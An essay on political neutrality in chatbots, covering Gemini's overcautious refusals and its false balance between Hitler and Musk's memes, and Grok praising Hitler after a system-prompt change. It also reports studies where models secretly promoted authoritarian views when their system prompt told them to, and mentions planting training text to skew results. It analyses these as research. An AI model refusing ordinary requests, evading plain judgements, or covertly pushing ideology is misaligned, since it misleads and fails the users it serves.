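The order of a ranking of rulers by the number of people they killed depends on the rules for counting, even though such a ranking seems to require no moral standard beyond the assumption that killing matters. The historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2011 that Germany under Hitler deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants, and the Soviet Union under Stalin about 6 million. Including other foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps, his figures rise to about 12 million and 9 million. Frank Dikötter attributes at least 45 million deaths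 to Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to famine in China. By his account, 2 to 3 million of these people died by torture or summary execution. Other estimates of the campaign's total death toll are lower.

| Rule for counting | Who probably comes first | Rough figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants killed deliberately | Hitler | 11 million |
| Noncombatant deaths from the ruler's policies, including famine | Mao | 45 million |
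| Deaths as a share of the country's own population | Pol Pot | one in five |

Famine deaths are hard to classify even under the first rule. Snyder's 6 million for Stalin includes about 3.3 million people who starved in Soviet Ukraine, because he considers that famine deliberate. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who also studied the archives, concluded that Stalin's policies helped cause the famine but that he didn't intend it. If they are right, more than half of the 6 million deaths don't belong in that row.

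Counting war deaths could change the second row. Roughly 40 million people died in the European part of the Second World War, which Hitler started, and counting them all against him would bring him close to Mao. But the machine's rule would have to specify whether to include German soldiers, and whether Stalin shares the blame for the invasion of Poland, in which he took part. The denominator in the third row is a problem because most of Hitler's victims were not German. A ranking by totals also partly measures how many people each ruler had within reach. Pol Pot comes last of the four on that measure because Cambodia had only about 8 million people.

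Finally, the machine can stay silent, which avoids an evaluation without expressing approval. "The machine said that Stalin did not act wrongly" describes a verdict, but "The machine did not say that Stalin acted wrongly" does not. Strauss blurred this distinction when he argued that Weber's view leads to nihilism. He claimed that if reason can't settle conflicts between values, then by reason's standards every preference, however evil, is as legitimate as any other. But calling two preferences equally legitimate is itself an evaluation. Someone who thinks that science can't rank them should conclude that science can't assess their legitimacy.

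Silence can still mislead. If a user asks whether Stalin approved the Katyn shootings, a machine that refuses to answer is withholding a fact rather than a judgement. And if it readily calls Hitler a murderer but declines to comment on Stalin, users will reasonably assume the difference means something. The designer could prevent this by having the machine never say whether a ruler was wicked. She would then have to decide whether it should also decline to judge a camp guard, a man who beats his children, and a user who asks whether he did wrong by forgetting his mother's birthday.

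## What language models say about dictators and other political figures

A designer who writes rules for words like "cruel" at least knows what she has decided, but a chatbot may describe Stalin in a way that nobody intended. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, pick up their vocabulary for dictators from enormous amounts of text. Developers then adjust the models in a second stage, called post-training, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A company that runs a chatbot also gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see. The text, the post-training and the system prompt all influence what the chatbot says about Stalin.

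### Two answers about Hitler

In February 2024 someone asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Elon Musk's memes on Twitter or Adolf Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that it wasn't possible to say definitively. The statistician Nate Silver asked it the same question and reported a similar reply.

In a memo to staff that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some of Gemini's text and image responses had shown bias and called this "completely unacceptable". A few days earlier another Google executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, had written that Gemini's image generator refused harmless requests because the model had become "way more cautious than we intended". The same caution may explain the answer about Hitler.

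Gemini's reply looks neutral because comparing harms requires weights, and people disagree about weights. But some comparisons have the same result whatever positive weights we use. For example, a train plan is worse than another if it takes longer and kills more people. Gemini could have answered that Hitler did more harm whether we count deaths, suffering or lost freedom, which would have required very little value judgement. By declining to do so, it suggested that the comparison was close.

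On 8 July 2025, a user of X (formerly Twitter) asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with a post that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in a flood in Texas. Grok recommended Hitler. In other posts it called itself "MechaHitler".

A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the line that day. In an apology on 12 July, it blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, not the underlying language model. xAI said the change had restored some old instructions for 16 hours, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. It said these had led Grok to echo extremist posts.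 Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

If xAI's account is right, Grok praised Hitler because it was following an instruction to match the tone of a post, and nobody told it to praise him. That instruction doesn't mention politics and applies equally to every user, but its effect depends on who is posting, and some of the people posting on X were Nazis.

Users share the strangest replies they get, so we can learn little from cases like these about how models usually describe rulers. To find that out, researchers have to ask models the same questions about many people.

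### Describing 3,991 people

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The figures were born after 1850, were alive in 1920 or later, and have Wikipedia articles in all six languages. Most are politicians or soldiers, but some are activists or economists, and a few are comedians.

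The researchers used two steps to assess how favourably a model describes a person. First, they typed only a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", as an ordinary user might. Then they opened a new conversation with the same model, pasted in the description, and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They didn't ask the models for opinions directly because answers to direct questions about controversial subjects change with the wording. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

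This method can detect attitudes that a search for evaluative words would miss, such as those conveyed through the choice and arrangement of facts. But it can also mistake facts for attitudes. A reader asked to guess the author's opinion of Stalin from a flat, accurate account of the Katyn shootings would probably say "negative", even if the account contained no evaluation. The method also uses the same model as author and judge, so if a Chinese model's description of Mao scores higher than an American model's, the Chinese description may be warmer, or the Chinese model may be more likely to rate any description as positive.

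To find patterns, Buyl and colleagues labelled each person with political tags from a set of 61, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. They treated each combination of model and language as a separate respondent, converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each tag. The largest pattern, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation between respondents, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Respondents answering in English, French or Spanish tended towards the progressive end.

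Models judged political figures differently depending on the language of the question. In Chinese, they were relatively positive about people who supported the Chinese state and very negative about its critics. In Russian, they were more favourable to people critical of the West. In English, French and Spanish, they gave similar answers, favouring people associated with human rights, equality and the environment.

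The models' assessments of political figures also varied with the region where their developers were based. Western models were relatively positive about advocates of minorities and human rights, and relatively critical of supporters of Marxism and nationalisation. The two models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

The researchers then combined both influences by comparing Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models described much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

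Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini described people with progressive views more favourably, while xAI's Grok did so for supporters of national sovereignty and centralised authority. In China, the search company Baidu's model favoured central planning more than Alibaba's, which seems to be aimed at an international market.

The study's title overstates what these results establish. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. They also found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, which few people would have predicted from the politics of the companies' founders.

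### World leaders and role models

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, questioned eight models more directly, in English and Mandarin. They asked about the current leaders of 197 countries, using 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy. A leader's score could range from −1 (complete disapproval) to +1 (complete approval). The researchers used a standard dataset of political regimes to classify the leaders as democratic or authoritarian.

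All eight models gave democratic leaders higher average scores in both languages. The table shows how far ahead those leaders were.

| Model | Developer's country | Lead of democratic leaders in English | Lead in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
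| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Democratic leaders' lead over authoritarian leaders shrank in Mandarin for six of the eight models. Most of them also rated leaders in general more favourably in Mandarin than in English. Ministral's average score for authoritarian leaders, for instance, rose from −0.21 in English to 0.28 in Mandarin, and its score for democratic leaders rose from −0.02 to 0.31. The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because those models often refused to answer.

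In English, both Chinese models preferred democratic leaders by a larger margin than any American model except Grok. On this evidence, an English speaker who wanted a chatbot that was hard on autocrats would have had no reason to avoid the Chinese ones.

The researchers also asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities, using prompts that didn't mention politics. In English, 38% of the people named were political figures, and 35.9% of those were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45.3% and 42%. Claude named Fidel Castro for Cuba, Gemini named Bashar al-Assad for Syria, and GPT-4o named Islam Karimov, who ruled Uzbekistan for its first 25 years of independence.

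Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the models often took "role model" to mean someone historically important, so these answers may not be the endorsements they sound like. When the researchers added a definition that referred to socially beneficial behaviour, the models named fewer authoritarian figures, though they still named some. The answers also depend on the country's history. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the politicians named were authoritarian, but a person who had to name an Uzbek president would also have had few democrats to choose from. It would have been better to name someone outside politics, such as a poet.

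### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

Psychologists have measured authoritarian attitudes with questionnaires since the 1940s. The best known is the F-scale, on which people rate their agreement with 30 statements, for example that an insult to our honour should always be punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave it to their eight models and scored the answers from 1 for strong disagreement to 6 for strong agreement. In English, Claude averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.03. All the models scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama reached 3.86.

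Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested whether a model's answers to a questionnaire predict how it will behave when somebody asks for help with a speech. They ran the tests in English on 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. They looked for three attitudes: aggression (support for harming people when a proper authority approves it), submission (willingness to obey authorities) and conventionalism (strong attachment to traditional norms).

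The models faced four tasks:

- *Closed questions*: choose a level of agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires, such as one that prefers law and order to more civil rights.
- *Open questions*: discuss the same statements in their own words.
- *Vignettes*: choose one of five actions in each of 120 invented situations.
- *Realistic prompts*: carry out 1,000 writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

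For the open questions, a panel of three other language models judged the answers, and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. Compared with human annotators, this strict panel caught just 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for these errors. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that the panel flagged, the estimated true share is

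$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.03}{0.38 - 0.03}$$

If the panel flagged 10% of a model's answers, for example, the estimate would be 0.07/0.35, or 20%. Each extra percentage point flagged adds nearly three points to the estimate, so the margins of error are wide. The corrected rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 52%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 100%. Rates for the other models ranged from 15% for YandexGPT to 79% for GigaChat, both Russian.

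On the realistic prompts, the highest rate for any finished model was 7.7%, and most were far lower. Models' scores on the closed questions had almost no correlation with their rates on the realistic prompts (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The correlation was higher for the open questions, at 0.65, but with only 14 models, even that figure is very uncertain.

One possible explanation is that a request for a policy statement gives a model fewer chances to express an authoritarian view than a statement about law and order does. Another is that developers train their models to avoid such views in ordinary use. Einwiller and colleagues could partly check the second explanation with Olmo 3, an American model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The version from before post-training already had a low rate on realistic prompts, so post-training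 can't explain much of the difference for Olmo 3.

The low rates on realistic prompts rose sharply when the researchers gave the models a system prompt telling them to promote authoritarian views secretly. On the open questions, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to follow the prompt, and YandexGPT 5 didn't change, for reasons nobody has established. Any company that builds a product on one of these models can write such a prompt, and its users may never see it.

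### Does a model's origin matter?

Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's country of origin doesn't predict how authoritarian it is. The three models with notably high rates were Grok 4.1 Fast from the United States, EuroLLM from the European Union and GigaChat from Russia. Buyl and colleagues, by contrast, found clear differences between regions.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model could reject obedience as a general principle and still describe Mao warmly, as many people have done. Einwiller and colleagues also worked only in English, whereas Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast when Chinese models answered in Chinese and American models in English. That comparison can't show how much of the contrast was due to the language and how much to the model's origin. Buyl and colleagues' regional averages don't completely separate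 the two either, because the researchers questioned each model only in languages it supported.

The samples are also too small to be conclusive. *AuAu* includes only two Chinese models, and four of its nine American entries are versions of the same small model at different stages of training. It gives good reason to doubt that authoritarian countries always produce authoritarian models, but it can't rule out a moderate difference on average.

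Researchers also disagree about how national differences get into a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies on how governments that control the media influence models through their training data. If a state fills its newspapers with praise for the leader, a model trained on them may repeat that praise even if no engineer intended it. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training and argues that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

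Both explanations may be partly right. A developer who wants to claim neutrality could say she didn't intend a bias that came from the training data, although she did choose the data. She would find it harder to say this about a bias from post-training, because her company hires the raters and tells them what a good answer is.

### Values in everyday conversations

Most people who use chatbots don't ask about Mao. For *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude over one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. They then had a version of Claude identify the values in each answer, and found 3,307 different values in total.

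The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer. Most of the common values were about doing the job well. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. When users asked for an analysis of controversial historical events, the value that stood out was "historical accuracy", an epistemic value that Max Weber would have approved of. Claude's accounts of those events could also have reflected other values, since the researchers measured which values were unusually frequent.

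Claude strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations. Users in these conversations were disproportionately likely to endorse rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while trying to get harmful or unethical material. Claude tended to state its ethical standards explicitly in these conversations.

The figure of 3,307 counts labels rather than distinct things Claude cares about, so "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" count as three. Some labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", appeared very rarely, and the researchers suspected that users had tricked the model into giving those answers. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that using Claude to judge Claude may bias the results, for example by making it find helpfulness too readily. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but they were checking whether each label fitted, and several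 different labels might fit the same answer.

Only 1.4% of the conversations showed no value. This isn't strong evidence that a neutral chatbot is impossible, because the researchers had already removed the more factual conversations and defined values broadly enough to include clarity. A chatbot that gave the dates of Stalin's rule in a well-organised list would express a value by that definition.

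### Where is zero?

To say that a model is biased in favour of dictators, we need to know what an unbiased model would say. Let $s$ be a model's score on some test and $z$ the score that a neutral respondent would get, so that the model's bias is $s - z$. If we compare two models, the neutral score cancels out:

$$(s_1 - z) - (s_2 - z) = s_1 - s_2$$

Researchers can find out which of two models treats Stalin more favourably without knowing what neutrality is. Buyl and colleagues make only this kind of comparison. For each tag, they subtract the average score across models, so a positive number means only that a model is more favourable than the others on average. If every model became more favourable to Stalin by the same amount, these numbers would stay the same.

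To judge a single model, we have to choose $z$. The F-scale allows at least three choices: the lowest possible score, which belongs to someone who strongly disagrees with every statement; the midpoint of the scale, 3.5; or the human average, which was about 3.84 in the 1950s.

| Model and language | Score | Compared with the lowest possible score (1) | Compared with the midpoint (3.5) | Compared with the human average (3.84) |
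|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, English | 1.89 | 0.89 above | 1.61 below | 1.95 below |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 3.86 | 2.86 above | 0.36 above | 0.02 above |

Llama in Mandarin is strongly authoritarian by the first standard, slightly authoritarian by the second and ordinary by the third. Claude is either a little too authoritarian or far less authoritarian than a neutral respondent, depending on the standard. More testing wouldn't show which description is right. The computer scientist David Rozado makes a similar point in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), warning that tests of left-wing and right-wing views inevitably have calibration biases of their own.

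Einwiller and colleagues use a baseline of zero, comparing each model with a respondent who rejects every authoritarian statement and accepts every statement that reverses one. By this standard, a model can count as substantially authoritarian even if it endorses authoritarian statements less often than random guessing would.

Zero is a reasonable target for authoritarian aggression, since few people would want a chatbot to support harming anyone just because the government approves. It is a much more debatable target for conventionalism, because a grandmother who went to prison for opposing a dictator would still score above zero if she wanted children to respect tradition. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations reflect a Western standpoint, and they invite people from other backgrounds to do their own audits.

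Buyl and colleagues decline to call any model neutral. They think their results support the philosophical claim that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, went further in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). He said that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to emphasise some things over others.

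De Bie is right about emphasis, but the study doesn't show that neutrality is impossible. If 19 clocks show different times, one of them might still be right. Showing that neutrality is impossible requires a separate argument, which Buyl and colleagues take from philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Chantal Mouffe. Neutrality in treatment can still be defined quite precisely, and a researcher could test for it by swapping the names in a description and checking whether the rating changes.

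*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test cases, so it needs correct answers to compare them with. An image recognition benchmark can use pictures that people have labelled as cats, but an ethics benchmark would need moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether those exist.

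The Moral Machine is an online survey that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Suppose a car company trained its software on the survey and advertised a high score as proof that its cars were ethical. The score would show only that the cars did what the respondents said they wanted. If most respondents were wrong, a car that scored highly would be wrong too. Some researchers have also proposed using philosophers' dilemmas as test questions, but philosophers designed many of those dilemmas to have no agreed answer.

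LaCroix and Luccioni claim only that researchers aren't entitled to assume there are moral facts, not that there are none. This doesn't show that a moral test is impossible. If there are moral facts and we know some of them, a test could include those, and the wrongness of the Katyn shootings would be a good candidate. They answer that such a test would still fail, because no set of cases could cover all the rare situations that arise. But a driving test can't cover every situation either, and it still gives us some evidence of how well a person drives.

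The argument works better against using scores to say how models ought to behave. Einwiller and colleagues can measure how often a model agrees with authoritarian statements without assuming any moral facts, because people can recognise an authoritarian statement whether or not they object to it. They need a moral premise only to say that the rate ought to be zero. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about a system's values instead of its ethics, because this prompts people to ask whose values they are. The developers and governments that have written rules for neutral chatbots have also had to answer that question.

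### Values in the text and values in the model

A text can express a value that its author doesn't hold. A lawyer, for example, can write a moving defence of a client she despises. The studies of language models mostly measure the values expressed in the text. In their second stage, Buyl and colleagues ask what "the person writing this text" thinks, although a language model wrote it. Huang and colleagues say that they judge values from patterns in the answers and make no claims about the model's intrinsic properties.

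The values in a model's text change easily, which is one reason for caution. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a political test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Before the test, they assigned each model a moral outlook through a set of answers to a moral questionnaire. The answers endorsed respect for authority in one version and rejected it in another. Six of the models landed on opposite sides of the social axis in the two versions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model's politics depend on the values and role that the prompt supplies, rather than being a fixed hidden trait.

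Users can have a similar influence without intending to. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, asked 21 models to judge opposing political statements about Brazil. They presented the user as left-wing, as right-wing or without any stated politics, to test whether the models' judgements changed with the user's politics. If a model's judgements do change in this way, researchers cannot attribute a single opinion of a politician to it.

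Still, a model may have values of its own even if its answers change under instruction. An actor who plays Stalin has his own political opinions, and we would learn more about them by talking to him after the show. Some of the models' tendencies are hard to change. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to promote authoritarian views even under a system prompt instructing it to do so, which looks more like a stable disposition than a passing feature of one text. In a modest sense, a model holds a value if it guides the model's answers across many different prompts, including prompts that push against it. Researchers can test for this, but a questionnaire given once in English is a poor test.

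When people say that a model holds a value, they sometimes also mean that it cares, for example, whether prisoners are shot. None of these studies tests that, and whether a chatbot's answers are neutral doesn't depend on it. A schoolchild who reads that Hitler and Musk are hard to compare has received a bad answer whether or not the model cares about anything.

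## Staying neutral between people who disagree

Someone who asks for a neutral chatbot may not mind if it has values, as long as it doesn't take sides on questions people still disagree about. Such a chatbot could condemn Stalin's executions and still decline to say who should win the next election. This is a more modest aim than having no values at all, and is roughly what liberal philosophers have asked of the state, which has to govern citizens who disagree about religion and how to live.

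### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Suppose a country has got rid of its dictator and must decide whether his old party may publish a newspaper. The government lets every party publish because it wants citizens to make up their own minds. The policy has *neutrality of justification*, because this reason favours no party, but not *neutrality of effect*, because one newspaper may flourish while another goes bankrupt.

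In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore asked the state only for neutrality of justification, meaning that it shouldn't defend its decisions by claiming that one view of the good life is better than another. John Rawls took a similar position in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought the state shouldn't set out to favour any "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. But he considered neutrality of effect impossible in practice, since any constitution will help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them.

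Neutrality of effect, where a chatbot leaves people's opinions unchanged, would be impractical and, worse, could require deception. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, imagines training a model until talking to it has no effect on how people intend to vote. If learning that her candidate had signed execution orders would change a voter's mind, the model would have to prevent that, perhaps by hiding the orders or lying about them. Good arguments ought to persuade people, so a shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that a chatbot is biased.

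The philosopher Joseph Raz argued against liberal neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought governments should help people to lead good lives, which requires judging which lives are good. In a later essay he argued that nobody can recommend a theory of justice without claiming that it is true, or at least reasonable. Someone who recommends neutrality therefore has to defend it on moral grounds. A citizen who thinks the state should enforce the true religion will reject both the defence and the neutrality.

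Larmore can accept most of this. He bases neutrality on equal respect for persons, which he doesn't claim is neutral. A referee can refuse bribes for moral reasons and still be neutral between the two teams. This is a good reply, but it limits what neutrality can cover. Just as the referee isn't neutral towards someone who wants to burn down the stadium, a liberal state isn't neutral towards a party that wants to abolish all the others.

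### Ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give several reasons why no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Being neutral affirms values such as tolerance and civility. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is also a political position. Doing nothing helps the stronger side. Nobody can verify neutrality, because nobody can be certain of a developer's intentions or an answer's effects. AI systems also learn from biased data. Their answers vary at random, so a system that was neutral on average could still give one user a slanted answer.

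Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The reason about moderation counts against a chatbot that gives centrist opinions, but not against one that gives none. The one about doing nothing concerns effects, which Larmore and Rawls never promised to equalise. A developer could also be neutral even if nobody could verify it. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it, so their title is stronger than their argument. They borrow Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it.

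Suppose a user asks whether a dictator's statue should stay in a capital's main square. The simplest way for a chatbot to stay neutral is to refuse to answer. The user knows it has refused, and it can't mislead her about the statue, but she learns nothing. Refusing does more harm when the question is about a minority's legal rights. It also introduces bias if the chatbot refuses one side's requests more often than the other's.

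A chatbot can also avoid the question by giving a related fact, for example that the statue has stood in the square since 1951. This is a little more useful than a refusal but more confusing, and it may not be neutral. Fisher and colleagues point out that someone who asks how much of a budget *should* go to schools, and hears how much goes to them now, may take the figure as an endorsement. Someone told the statue's date could similarly infer that it deserves to stay.

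A balanced answer presents all the reasonable viewpoints. It gives the user more information than the other methods for a single answer, but it takes longer to read, and giving weak arguments equal space can make them look as good as strong ones. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the word "reasonable" from Rawls, who deliberately left it vague.

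The user could read several one-sided answers side by side, each from a different system, instead of one balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a free press, in which every newspaper may be biased but readers can buy more than one. The drawback is that the user has to compare contradictory answers and may read only the one she likes. A variety of systems also doesn't guarantee a variety of opinions. Fisher and colleagues cite research that found a liberal bias in most models, and a group without money may not be able to build its own model.

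Disclosure tells users about a system's political slant but doesn't remove it. A chatbot can attach a warning to a single answer, or its developer can publish what Fisher and colleagues call a "Political Nutrition Label", which lists the system's leanings on economic and social questions and the likely sources of bias. Users can then take those leanings into account when they choose a system. However, Fisher and colleagues report that biased models can still influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Whoever writes the label also has to decide which position counts as neutral.

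Two of the eight methods require opposite behaviour. Under "uniform neutrality", a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. Under "reflective neutrality", it mirrors each user's views. If a former prisoner and a former guard both ask about the statue, a uniform chatbot gives them the same answer, while a reflective one tells each of them what they already think. The reflective chatbot favours no group of users, but it would be odd to call it neutral about the statue.

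Fisher and colleagues also tested how models handled different kinds of questions. They decided in advance that political opinions called for balance, whereas the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a plain answer. GPT-4o gave balanced answers to 99.3% of the opinion questions and plain answers to 64.6% of the questions about rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced answers to 68.8% of the questions about rights and avoided another 16.7%. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o did the labelling. In a small check, its labels matched those of human annotators only 75% of the time. But the test shows how easily models can extend balance to questions that the researchers considered settled. The researchers describe their choice of which questions need balance as subjective.

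### Asking both sides

Stray proposes to let the people who disagree on a controversial question judge a chatbot's answer. The chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this "maximum equal approval" and models it on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. In the survey, people judge whether the answer represents their view fairly, among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted.

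Suppose one group wants to remove the statue and another wants to keep it as a piece of history. Researchers show both groups four answers.

| Answer | Removers who approve | Keepers who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly the case for removing it | 85% | 30% |
| B: mostly the case for keeping it | 25% | 80% |
| C: one sentence for each side | 50% | 50% |
| D: the best arguments for each side | 68% | 68% |

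Answers C and D each get equal approval from both sides, but D gets more approval than C, so the chatbot should give D. Nobody has to decide whether the statue should go in order to make this choice. The developer could then train a model to predict the results of such surveys, much as developers already train models to predict which answers raters will prefer.

Now suppose the researchers add some letters from prisoners to answer D, and get an answer E that 90% of the removers and 72% of the keepers approve. Both groups like E better than D, but strict equality still selects D. Stray also describes his rule as choosing the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously", which suggests comparing each answer's lowest score. If $a_i(x)$ is the share of group $i$ that approves of answer $x$, the chatbot would then choose the $x$ that maximises

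$$\min_i a_i(x)$$

This selects E, because 72% is more than 68%. Since everyone involved prefers E, giving up strict equality seems sensible here, though the keepers might complain that the chatbot serves the other side better. Choosing between these versions requires a view about fairness that the survey can't provide.

Stray writes that AI systems can't and shouldn't be value-free, and he doesn't claim that his own rule is. He defends equal approval on the grounds that the people who disagree have equal dignity, not that their opinions have equal merit. A company with millions of users can't work out the right moral position on every dispute in every country, so it needs a fair default. This is close to Larmore's argument about the state.

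### Who counts as a side

Suppose 2% of the population admires the dictator and thinks he was right to have thousands of people shot. The removers and the keepers make up 49% each. The admirers dislike answer D, which treats the killings as a crime, so the researchers write answer F, which adds the best case for the killings.

| Answer | Removers (49%) | Keepers (49%) | Admirers (2%) | Whole population |
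|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 68% | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| F | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the admirers don't count as a side, the chatbot gives D. If they do, D's lowest score falls to 5%, and the chatbot gives F. Satisfying this group, which makes up 2% of the population, lowers overall approval from 67% to 40%. Majority rule counts people, so such a small group would not have changed the result, but Stray's rule gives each group the same weight whatever its size. He considers this an advantage because it protects minorities.

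These numbers may be unfair to Stray. The survivors can accept that an answer represents them accurately without agreeing with the admirers, and an answer that reported the admirers' reasons in a sentence, without arguing for them, might do better than F with everyone else. But people deeply involved in a dispute tend to see even careful accounts as hostile. Stray thinks that on a question like whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

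He also doesn't think every position deserves representation. A position is significant if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people. A cut-off by size would exclude the admirers, but it would also exclude the dictator's surviving prisoners, who might also be 2% of the population. Consequences don't separate the two groups either, since the admirers' views would have very serious consequences if they came to power. The obvious difference is that one group suffered the killings and the other approves of them, and a designer who relies on that difference is making a moral judgement.

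The number of people who seem to hold a position is also easy to fake. Stray warns that someone could inflate it by planting text in a model's training data.

Before surveying anyone, the designer has to decide that the question is open. The media scholar Daniel Hallin observed in 1986 that journalists treat some matters as settled, some as legitimate controversies and some opinions as unacceptable, and that they give both sides only for the controversies. What falls into each category changes over time. In the United States in 1850, slavery was a matter of political dispute. A chatbot that gave both sides of every public controversy would have presented the case for slavery alongside the case against it, and a survey of voters alone would have left out almost all enslaved people.

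Treating too many questions as settled is also dangerous, because a government could declare its own record beyond dispute. Stray would rather include too many views than too few. He would even give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that the arguments for a round one prove more convincing. This is probably harmless when the question is the shape of the earth, but giving an admirer of mass murder the best arguments for it would do more harm if the opposing arguments failed to persuade them.

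### Averaging over moral theories

A designer could try to avoid choosing sides by consulting moral theories instead of people. The machine gives each theory a weight and calculates a weighted average of how good each theory rates an act:

$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i\,V_i(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of theory $i$ and $V_i(A)$ is the value of act $A$ according to that theory. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty usually interpret each weight as the probability that its theory is true.

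Suppose the dictator offers to leave peacefully in return for an amnesty. A theory that looks only at consequences gives the amnesty a value of 10, because it prevents a civil war. A theory that demands punishment for murderers gives it a value of $-k$. Both give refusal a value of 0. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the amnesty has an average value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4k = 6 - 0.4k$$

The machine recommends the amnesty if $k$ is less than 15 and refusal if it is more. But neither theory fixes $k$ on the other's scale. As with a utility function, multiplying all of a theory's values by 3 leaves its own preferences unchanged, but could raise $k$ from 10 to 30 and reverse the recommendation. To choose a common scale, somebody has to say how many deaths in a civil war are as bad as one unpunished murderer, which is what the two theories disagree about.

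One proposal is to rescale the theories so that their values vary by the same amount across the available options. With only two options, the theory with the larger weight then always wins, even if the choice is trivial according to that theory and catastrophic according to the other. Philosophers who favour such a method defend it with arguments about how to treat theories fairly, so choosing it still involves a value judgement.

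The weights cause a similar problem. Even if the designer gives every theory the same weight, the result depends on how she counts the theories. If she splits the theory about consequences into two versions, its total share rises from a half to two-thirds. She must also decide whether to include a theory on which the dictator's killings were admirable. Even with a weight of 0.001, such a theory would dominate the average if a million units of value were at stake under it. She could give it a weight of zero because she is sure it is false, and most people would agree with her, but the machine's rule would then no longer be neutral.

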